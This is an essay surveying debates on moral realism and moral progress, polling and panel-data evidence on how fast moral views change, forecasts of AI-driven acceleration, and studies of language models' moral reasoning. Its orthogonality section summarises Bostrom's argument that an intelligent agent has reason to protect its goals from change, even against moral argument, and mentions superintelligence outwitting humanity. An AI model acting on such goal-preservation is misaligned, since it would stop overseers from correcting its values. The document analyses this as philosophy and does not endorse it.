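Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that evolution gives moral realists no new reason to worry, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, evolution has pushed us in roughly the right direction by making us value what we enjoy. If not, many of our values are mistaken, and realists should simply accept it. But this argument leaves open which is true, and we need to know that before we can say that moral knowledge has grown.

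Another common reply is that the dilemma proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes the objection that the same argument would undermine realism about reasons for belief. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as good evidence, but few people want to conclude that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

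Huemer makes a similar comparison with mathematics. Numbers do not cause anything either, yet people know that seven is prime. Street could answer that false beliefs about number are dangerous in a way that false moral beliefs are not. Someone who sees four wolves enter a wood and three come out is in danger if they conclude that none are left, because one is still there. It is much harder to explain why a belief about duty would need to be true to be useful.

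William FitzPatrick, quoted at length in Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), may have the best reply. He argues that our ancestors had to judge accurately which mushrooms were good to eat and which men were bad to fight. Later people applied the same kind of thinking to wider questions, such as what it means for a person to live well. They could then discover that racist voting laws were wrong by learning that race has nothing to do with voting responsibly. We accept that physicists extended abilities that evolved for throwing spears, so we should not assume that moral thinkers cannot do something similar.

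This makes moral discovery less mysterious, but physicists can check their extensions against experiments, while people can check moral ones only against further judgements and the experience of living by them. So I think Street's argument leaves realism possible but removes any confidence that reflection alone must lead to moral truth.

### Nagel on reasons people could not yet see

Huemer's comparison of moral progress with scientific progress may not hold in every case. Thomas Nagel (2023), in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, is also a realist, but he thinks that moral truth is not always timeless. Morality concerns what people have reason to do, and he holds that a reason applies to people only if they can recognise it. What they can recognise depends partly on history, so only some moral advances are discoveries of what was true all along.

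In his review *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, John Cottingham gives two of Nagel's examples. Pre-modern people had no idea that a government's legitimacy might depend on consent, so they could not have grasped the reasons for a right to free expression. But Nagel finds it hard to believe that the ancient Greeks had no access to the sense that there was "something sickening" about slavery. He is therefore less forgiving than Rosen, who excused an ancient lord for trading in slaves.

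Cottingham objects that Nagel never says what makes moral claims true. Nagel answers that nothing makes them true and that they are "just true in themselves". Cottingham thinks this answer comes close to mere assertion.

In *Reflections of a Moral Realist* (Setiya, 2023), Kieran Setiya asks why Nagel doesn't say that human rights always existed, and that we can't blame people who lacked the concepts to see them. Setiya is not sure what depends on the answer, but it may matter quite a lot for new powers. Suppose a society can redesign its descendants' minds before anyone has the concepts to see what is wrong with doing so. If moral claims become true only once people can grasp them, the society does nothing wrong by going ahead. If they were true already, it does a great wrong for which nobody is to blame. The second description seems better, because the descendants would have the same complaint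 in either case.

Both men think progress can depend on new concepts. Setiya suspects that people need them now to think about humanity's long-term future, but he admits that seeing the need does not show how to meet it.

### Sauer's explanation without moral facts

Sauer agrees with Huemer that moral progress is real and has a direction, but he thinks it is explained by cultural evolution rather than moral facts. People have long been able to reason, and some have always argued against prejudice, so he asks why the liberal changes came only in the last few centuries if reason was the cause.

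He prefers an explanation from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that doesn't need to appeal to moral facts. Henrich argues that the medieval Church's rules on marriage and the family broke up Europe's tight networks of relatives, and that over the following centuries people became more analytical, more self-controlled and readier to cooperate with strangers.

This explanation is a serious rival to Huemer's, but both could be true. Modern science also arose late and for particular historical reasons, and that doesn't make physics less true. If the Church's marriage rules made Europeans more analytical, the rules may also have made them better at noticing moral truths. Sauer can reply that the moral truths would then add nothing to the explanation.

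Sauer also denies that societies had much moral disagreement to overcome. Oliver Curry and colleagues searched records of 60 societies for moral judgements on seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing things fairly. In 99.9 per cent of cases, people considered the cooperation good. Sauer adds that if there were moral facts, we should expect more disagreement, because most people know very little about the facts that physicists and economists discover.

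But people can agree that fairness is good and still disagree about who is entitled to it. Plato and a modern opponent of slavery could both have praised fairness and disagreed about enslaving foreigners. Sauer thinks that many such disputes are about non-moral facts. Some are, but Himmler seems to have understood that his victims suffered. The comparison with physics is also doubtful. Everybody knows some facts about the world, such as that fire burns, and the basic moral truths might be equally obvious.

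On Sauer's account, societies improve mainly because their institutions preserve what works. Markets enable strangers to cooperate without having to care about one another, and elections give ambitious people a reason to serve the majority. Much of this is progress in conduct, and people can benefit from it without understanding it. He compares moral values to headlights, which show only a little of the road but are enough for the whole trip. Such limited guidance is less reassuring when a society faces a situation nobody has dealt with before, and it does not show whether the society is heading in the right direction.

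### Change without advance

Relativists think nothing is morally right except from some point of view. They can say that countries come to agree because of trade and conquest, and that people refuse to go back to older moral views because of habit. Sauer quotes the philosopher Bruce Waller, who suggests that he opposes cruelty to animals because he saw *Bambi* at an impressionable age, and that he would happily eat meat if he had seen *Rambo* instead. Waller holds his belief firmly, but that is no evidence that he discovered anything.

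Relativism fits the history fairly well but has more trouble with reformers. If the only standards that apply to a slaveholding society are its own, its first abolitionists were mistaken unless they could show that it was violating its own code. A relativist can say that the abolitionists were right by their own standards, but must also say that the slaveholders were right by theirs. Few abolitionists would have recognised this as what they meant when they called slavery wrong.

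### What these views imply about growing power

The more a society can shape what people value, the less it can learn from their approval. If a government gave every child a drug that made them content with their place, they would all agree that things had improved and none would want to go back, but this would show only that the drug worked.

For a realist, such a society may be wrong by a moral standard it has never discovered. Huemer thinks that moral beliefs tend to improve, but he allows that we may still lack much moral knowledge. The process he describes takes centuries and moves in small steps, each fairly close to what people already believe. A new power may arrive within a decade and require a much larger change in moral belief.

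For a constructivist, the society acts wrongly if its own reflection would not support what it does. It could in principle discover this by reflecting, but it may act first. If the standard is what everyone affected could accept, as Anderson holds, private reflection will not be enough, and the drugged children can no longer give an honest answer.

For a relativist, a society has kept pace if it foresees what its new powers will do and applies its own code to them consistently. The parents who approve the drug may have misjudged its effects or broken their own rules about consent. If they have done neither, a relativist can say that she dislikes the result, but not that the parents have failed to understand something.

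## How fast moral views have changed

If a new power can arrive within a decade, it matters how long people take to change their moral views. Researchers can't measure moral understanding directly, but they can count the years between an argument and a law, track what people tell pollsters, or record what people do. Each of these can change without the others. For example, meat production has grown even as concern for animals has grown.

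### From argument to law

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of sex between men. Both wrote long before the law changed. By contrast, nuclear fission was used in war less than seven years after its discovery.

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Germantown protest, 1688 | Philadelphia Quakers forbid members to own slaves, 1776 | 88 |
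| Germantown protest, 1688 | Britain's abolition act, 1833 | 145 |
| Germantown protest, 1688 | Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, 1865 | 177 |
| Bentham's essay, about 1785 | France decriminalises sodomy, 1791 | about 6 |
| Bentham's essay, about 1785 | England and Wales decriminalise sex between men, 1967 | about 180 |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | under 7 |

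As the table shows, the delay depends heavily on the end point, and it depends just as much on the starting point. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slaveholding in a sermon in about 380. Counting from then, Britain took more than 1,450 years to abolish slavery. People who draw up such lists also start with a reform that succeeded and look back for its first defender, so they leave out arguments that never led to reform.

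These delays mostly measure how far ahead of everyone else a few people were, rather than how long an argument takes to persuade people. Bentham never published his essay, and it first appeared in full in 1978, so it can't have influenced the members of Parliament who changed the law in 1967. The Germantown Quakers sent their protest to higher meetings, which declined to act on it.

The delays are much shorter if we measure them from when someone influential took up the cause. Britain abolished slavery 46 years after campaigners founded their society against the slave trade. In 1957 a government committee recommended changing the law on sex between men, and Parliament did so ten years later.

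Fission is an unusually fast example of technological progress, because a government at war spent about two billion dollars on it. Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion since the 1950s and still have no commercial power station. Moral campaigns can also be quick. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines formed a coalition in 1992, and governments signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1997. But in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, as Buchanan and Powell would expect of countries that feel threatened.

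### Opinion on same-sex marriage

Opinion polls leave less room for this kind of selection, since pollsters ask the same question for years without knowing how the answers will change. In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. The figure was 60 per cent in May 2015, just before the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, and 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Gallup (2026) reports that support has since fallen to 65 per cent.

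The latest poll has a margin of error of four points, so a six-point fall between two such polls is only just too large to be explained by chance. But support for same-sex marriage has fallen in every annual poll since 2023, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most of the change is among Republicans (Fortune, 2026), whose support fell from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026 (Axios, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, 2026). Some of them may have changed their minds, but supporters may also have left the party while opponents joined it.

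Support for a law is different from a moral judgement. Gallup also asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, regardless of what the law should be. In 2009, 49 per cent said they were, while only 40 per cent wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. By 2023, 64 per cent accepted the relationships and 71 per cent supported legal recognition of the marriages, so some people evidently support a legal right to do something they consider wrong. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (2018) disputes the popular account that the legal victory of 2015 followed a sudden swing in approval of same-sex relationships.

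Single polls are also noisy. Gallup found 28 per cent support for same-sex marriage in March 2005 and 39 per cent about six weeks later, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

Same-sex marriage is a poor guide to moral change in general, because people picked it as an example after seeing how quickly opinion had changed. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, calls that change extraordinary and notes that most American attitudes are reasonably stable. The World Values Survey is broader, and has questioned people in dozens of countries since the 1980s. The political scientist Christian Welzel combines its questions on personal autonomy, equality between the sexes, sexual and reproductive choice, and having a say in public life into an index of "emancipative values". The index has risen in most countries with long records, generally in small steps. Attitudes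 on a single issue can still move the other way. The share of Americans who told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026.

### Changing minds or changing generations

A society's views can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. If most change happens in the second way, views can change only as fast as one generation replaces another.

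Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test to tell these apart. They used an American survey that questioned the same people three times, two years apart. Suppose a woman opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably support it in the third interview too, so her second answer is a better guide to her third than her first was. If she has a settled view and simply gave an unusual answer on one occasion, her first two answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey express this as:

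expected third answer = *a* + *b* × [*w* × second answer + (1 − *w*) × first answer]

Here *a* is a constant, *b* measures how predictable people's answers are, and *w* is the weight on the more recent answer. A *w* of 0.5 means no sign of lasting change, and values closer to 1 are stronger evidence that changes last.

One question was whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview than in the first. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did, about 18 more than expected. So less than 1 per cent of the sample showed any sign of a lasting change of mind.

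Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour for lasting change in people's answers. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no evidence of it, and on most of the others less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change. On several questions, lasting change was more common among people under about 30. The main exception was gay rights, where answers to all six questions showed people changing their minds. Support for legalising marijuana also grew quickly in these years, but mostly because younger generations were replacing older ones.

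In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley applied a different statistical method to the same questions, analysing each group of interviewees separately. A model of settled views fitted the answers better in 71 per cent of cases, and a model of lasting change fitted better in 16 per cent. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home, or went to bars.

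Four years is a short time for detecting changes in people's views. Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found lasting change on most questions. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that these changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, or less than a tenth of a point on a typical five-point scale. Their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries also found that change was common but usually small. In the United States, graduates changed less than people without a degree, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that education keeps people open to new moral arguments.

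If everybody moved the same distance in the same direction, Kiley and Vaisey's test would not detect the change, because the constant *a* would absorb it.

### A speed limit on moral change

Generational replacement changes moral views slowly, as a rough calculation shows. If adult life runs from 20 to 80, with equal numbers at every age, one adult in sixty is replaced each year. If the new adults are 40 percentage points more likely to hold some view than the old people they replace, support for it grows by 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.7 points a year. Going from 30 to 60 per cent would take 45 years.

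Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 percentage points between 1996 and 2022. With a 40-point gap between young and old, generational replacement would account for only about 17 of those points. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age had supported it, support would have risen by only 43 points. Many people must therefore have changed their minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) draws the same conclusion from the speed of the shift.

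Kiley and Vaisey think large numbers of people can change their minds when an issue gets a great deal of public attention and political leaders change their positions. But public attention is limited, so views on only a few issues can change this quickly at once. A society that suddenly faced twenty new moral questions probably could not change its views on all of them as quickly as it did on same-sex marriage.

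Slowing ageing would lower the limit on how fast moral views can change through generational replacement. Jonas worried that it would leave societies with too few young people. If adult life lasted 120 years instead of 60, replacement would take twice as long, and the shift from 30 to 60 per cent would take 90 years.

### The belief that morality is declining

Many people have long thought that morality is declining. The Roman historian Livy lamented his fellow citizens' moral collapse more than 2,000 years ago. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less honest, kind or decent. On 84 per cent of these questions, the majority said that morality had declined. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

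Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether people are usually helpful or whether the respondent had been mugged in the past year. 4.5 million Americans had answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been declining, the answers should have grown worse over that period. But on average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers, so Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion.

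That figure is compatible with a real change, because people in any one year disagree so much that even a sizeable trend explains little of the variation in answers. If the share of people who called others helpful fell steadily from 55 to 45 per cent, the year would explain only about 0.3 per cent of the variation. A change as large as the one on same-sex marriage would explain about 6 per cent. The surveys therefore rule out a collapse in everyday decency but not a modest decline or improvement. Other evidence points to improvement. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite a study of laboratory games in which people became more willing to cooperate between 1956 and 2017, and historical records suggest that murder and slavery have become much rarer over the centuries.

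Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion arises because people hear more about bad behaviour than good, while their memories of past bad behaviour fade faster, so the present looks worse than the past. If this is right, people should see little decline in periods they cannot remember. Participants thought that kindness and honesty had declined during their own lifetimes, but not in the 40 years before they were born. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated this experiment with 533 people and found the same pattern. This pattern fits the explanation, though Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that the illusion may have other causes.

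Bradley's remark about ethical infants may partly reflect this illusion, but his complaint doesn't depend on it. If people are about as decent as they were in 1965 and far more powerful, the gap he described between power and ethics has grown. Everyday decency, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, is also very different from understanding what we owe to people who will be alive in eighty years.

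### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that power may soon grow much faster, because artificial intelligence could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

One thought experiment squeezes the century after 1925 into a decade. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. History would simply run faster if people also thought and acted ten times faster, but they would still need as long as ever to think, argue and hold elections. It would be like living through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

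Their forecast depends on how fast research effort grows. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because each computation achieves more and companies keep buying more computers. AI still contributes much less research than people do, but once it contributes as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort should grow enormously.

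More research effort does not bring progress in proportion. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. Economists capture both effects in a formula:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level that technology has already reached, and *c* is a constant. To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, *S* has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10. Discoveries then get harder ten times as quickly, so *S* must also grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. After a decade, *S* has to be roughly 620 times its original size (21.5 × 1.4^10).

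In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year. After ten years it would be about ten million times larger, which by this formula would bring more than three centuries of progress.

One sign of how quickly AI systems are improving is the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests such systems, defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that it was doubling roughly every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that it had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March reduced the results for recent systems by up to a fifth. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds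 itself*, by the AI company Anthropic (June 2026), give estimates closer to four months. The length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR says its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

This growth is rapid, but task length measures power only indirectly, because a system that can complete long tasks may still affect very few people.

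### Reasons to doubt the forecast

AI researchers have been divided over how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the typical respondent saw about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent also gave a 20 per cent chance that explosive progress would follow within two years of machines being able to outperform people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. The survey predates most of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but the figures had hardly changed since 2016.

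Tests can also exaggerate how well AI systems can do real research. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that test problems are well defined and give quick feedback, while researchers have to choose which problems to pursue and may wait days for a result. They expect AI to overcome these difficulties, but the growth in task length does not prove that it will.

The most important objection is that research needs more than thinking. Chemists need laboratories, doctors testing a drug have to wait to see what happens to the patients, and a five-year soil test takes five years even with a million AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that better simulations would replace some experiments, and that AI could design the rest to yield far more information. In a footnote, however, they consider a model in which extra researchers quickly run out of useful things to do until the next experiment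 finishes. In that model, multiplying research effort by ten million speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They admit that this makes the case for a century of progress in a decade less clear.

They also point out that progress is an average over many fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset slow ones in medicine. This supports their forecast but makes it less alarming, because a century's worth of theorems would raise fewer moral questions than as many years' worth of new ways to alter human beings, which depend more on slow experiments. Some dangerous powers could still arrive quickly, though, since software that can break into hospitals or power stations doesn't require such experiments.

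### Ten years of moral change

On the assumptions used above, a sixth of the adult population is replaced in ten years, and the whole of it more than one and a half times in a century. If a century of technological progress took place in ten years, most of the people judging the new powers would have formed their moral views before any of those powers existed.

Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would rise 17 points in a decade, enough to turn a large minority into a majority on one issue. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many issues to arise at once in the decade, including the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space and the control of new weapons. Most of these would not get the years of public attention that same-sex marriage received.

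Governments can act before public opinion changes. The landmine treaty took five years, but campaigners could appeal to an old, familiar rule against weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately. Legislators deciding whether a computer program can be wronged would have no such rule, and many might be hearing the question for the first time.

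## Whether more capable agents understand morality better

The intelligence that lets an agent invent a new pesticide might also help it work out whether to sell it. If so, the most capable agents would tend to have the best moral judgment, and the gap between power and moral understanding might partly close by itself. The worry that power will outgrow moral understanding assumes instead that the two grow separately.

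For that to happen, greater intelligence would have to bring better moral understanding, and better understanding would have to bring better conduct. Either could happen without the other. Suppose the pesticide company appoints a far more intelligent director. She might master the toxicology quickly and still see nothing wrong with poisoning foreigners, or she might see what is wrong with it more clearly than anyone else in the company and still sign.

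### Socrates and Hume

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong, because people always do what they think best. Those who act badly must therefore be mistaken about what is best. When somebody says she knew better but gave in to pleasure, Socrates thinks she misjudged how large the pleasure was. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and a person skilled at measuring them would not be fooled. He also held that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer, so he would say that the director who signs for her bonus loses more than she gains, without realising it.

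Aristotle objected that the Socratic view, that understanding brings good conduct, plainly conflicts with how people behave. He partly accepted it, though, comparing people who give in to temptation with drunks, who can recite what they know without using it. One can also defend the Socratic view by counting something as understanding only if the person acts on it. But then understanding brings good conduct by definition, and it becomes much harder to show that intelligence brings understanding.

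David Hume thought that reason can tell people what the facts are and how to get what they want, but cannot by itself make them want anything. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. But Hume also thought that most people feel some sympathy for others, and reasoning can show them who is suffering and how to help. Harris's confidence that better thinking improves conduct is reasonable for people like that, but better thinking would only help a director who cared nothing for the villagers to avoid lawsuits.

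### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended a similar idea to every possible mind in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. An artificial agent could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

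Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very stupid agent may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

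The thesis fits well with Hume's view but does not depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do move people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also argues that intelligent agents usually have a reason to protect their goals from change. An agent that wants paperclips will expect there to be fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it should avoid anything that might change this goal, which could include moral argument. Humans often let their values drift, and he suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are.

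The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal one likes, and it does not establish how often intelligent agents will have bad goals. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites the thesis to reject the argument that people grew kinder and less violent as they advanced, so a superintelligence would be benevolent too. But showing that a clever agent could be cruel does not show that it is likely to be. A better answer is that people's moral views changed for other reasons as well, including protest and greater safety. Britain, for example, abolished slavery long before scores on intelligence tests rose considerably in the twentieth century.

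*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* supports the thesis with examples of gifted scientists who did evil, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's germ warfare experiments on prisoners. These cases prove that high intelligence does not guarantee decency, but they were not chosen at random, so they cannot show that intelligence makes no difference.

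### What a realist can say in reply

A moral realist can object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow for the agents he fears. An agent able to outwit humanity would need to understand physics, psychology and its own workings. It would be strange if it could question every belief but never ask whether its goals were worth pursuing. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have similarly argued that people who warn about AI use a broad idea of intelligence to predict AI's power, but a narrow one to argue that AI could have any goal.

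The strongest version of the reply adds that reason can discover moral truths, as Huemer thinks, and that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then discover that it should not kill everyone, and so would not do it.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which defends Bostrom, points out that this reply needs two views besides moral realism. One is moral cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. The other is moral internalism, the view that judging an act wrong brings some motivation not to do it. Philosophers dispute all three.

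Realism and cognitivism help explain how an intelligent agent could come to understand morality better, but only internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate whoever makes them, gives a reason to expect the agent to behave better. On most versions of internalism, a moral judgment provides only *some* motivation, which a large enough bonus could outweigh. To guarantee good conduct, a realist would have to claim that moral understanding overrides every competing motive, which is close to what Socrates believed.

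Bostrom himself takes seriously the idea that intelligence could improve moral understanding. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes him as saying that humans have an imperfect grasp of right and wrong, but that "a superintelligence could understand these things better". One can consistently expect a machine to know more about ethics than we do and still fear it.

Bostrom thinks that even if moral truths motivated everyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to understand them. For example, a being that had never felt pain might be unable to fully grasp why pain is bad. This preserves the orthogonality thesis, but it also means such an agent's moral understanding would not have kept up with its intelligence.

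### Intelligence and conduct in human beings

In the 1970s the psychologist James Rest devised the Defining Issues Test to measure people's moral reasoning. It presents dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Participants rank the considerations that matter most, and score higher for choosing general principles over self-interest or obedience to rules. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to score higher, as do people with more education.

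It is less clear that more capable agents understand morality better. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students to retake a moral reasoning test, answering as a left-wing radical would, and conservative students' scores went up. These students could evidently already produce the "more advanced" answers but didn't agree with them, so the test may partly measure political outlook.

The evidence on conduct is mixed. In a 1980 review, Augusto Blasi found that most studies linked more advanced moral reasoning with better behaviour, though often not strongly. A large study of Swedish military conscripts found that men with higher intelligence scores were less likely to be convicted of violent crimes. This may not be because they understood morality better, since intelligent people usually have better ways of making a living and may be harder to catch. Criminal records also leave out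 legal harm. Professional ethicists, who have plenty of practice at moral reasoning, seem to behave much like their colleagues.

Intelligence may give little protection against the bias that Anderson found in slaveholders, and a more intelligent slaveholder could probably find better arguments for slavery. Keith Stanovich and colleagues concluded in 2013 that people's tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours their own opinions has little to do with their intelligence.

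### Does feeling powerful make people more self-centred?

Power might even damage moral understanding by making people pay less attention to how things look to others. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested this in several experiments, reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). The best known, described in Live Science's *Your Boss Really is Clueless*, involved 57 students. Some recalled a time when they had power over somebody, and others a time when somebody had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead.

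A person drawing an E on her forehead can make it read correctly either to herself or to anyone facing her. *A Matter of Perspective* (Adams, 2007) reports that students who had recalled having power were three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves. In two further experiments, participants who felt powerful were more likely to forget that other people lacked information they had themselves.

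The forehead result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2016 replication from a large project called Many Labs 3. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the experiment in person and tried similar versions online in the United States and Britain. Only the American online results leaned in the expected direction.

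They combined their results into an odds ratio, which compares the odds of drawing a self-centred E in the two groups. A value of 1 would mean power made no difference. The combined ratio was 0.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. This range is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but not with anything close to a threefold difference.

We would have learned little about morality even from a reliable result. People can draw a letter for someone else to read without caring what happens to them, and a torturer may be very good at imagining his victim's point of view. A student who spends a few minutes remembering a summer job as a supervisor is also in a very different position from a planter who has owned people all his life, though Galinsky argued that remembering power has the same effects as having it. The evidence that power corrupts moral judgement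 is still mainly historical.

### Asking language models for moral advice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They have become much more capable in a few years, so researchers can compare the moral judgement of weaker and stronger models.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York Times advice columnist. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

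As the word "perceived" in the title indicates, Dillion and colleagues measured how good the advice seemed to members of the public, who may prefer a clear and friendly answer to a correct one. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of a similar study, in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. Dillion and colleagues' ratings also could not reveal a mistake shared by the model, the philosopher and the public.

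*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) broke moral judgement into smaller tasks. Six models and a group of ordinary people had to identify what mattered morally in a story, weigh it, explain why it mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would like to know. Members of the public then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a machine. On 12 stories from earlier research, none of the models did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any task. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o's answers on what mattered morally would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with a human answer.

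The researchers then wrote 12 new stories, removing morally loaded words and burying the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time, three models did worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat an ordinary person about 41 per cent of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people.

The new stories are closer to what an agent with a new power faces, since nobody will have marked the relevant facts for it. But the differences were fairly small, all six models are now old, and the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story. They had also used GPT-4o to rewrite the new stories, which may have given that model an advantage.

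### Do stronger models do better?

More recent evidence comes from MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should make. Models had scored poorly on it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected the low scores were partly due to the test, because a sensible essay leaves out many relevant points. They asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much these covered of what was in the philosophers' schemes.

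| Model | Score for its own analysis | Philosophers' points covered by its marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The first three models are far more capable than the other four. They scored about 15 points higher on average when writing an analysis, but only about 3 points higher when listing what an analysis should include. Models seem to learn which considerations are relevant fairly easily from reading a lot of human writing. Their ability to combine those considerations into a good answer improves more with capability, though that may be due to better writing and planning as well as better moral understanding.

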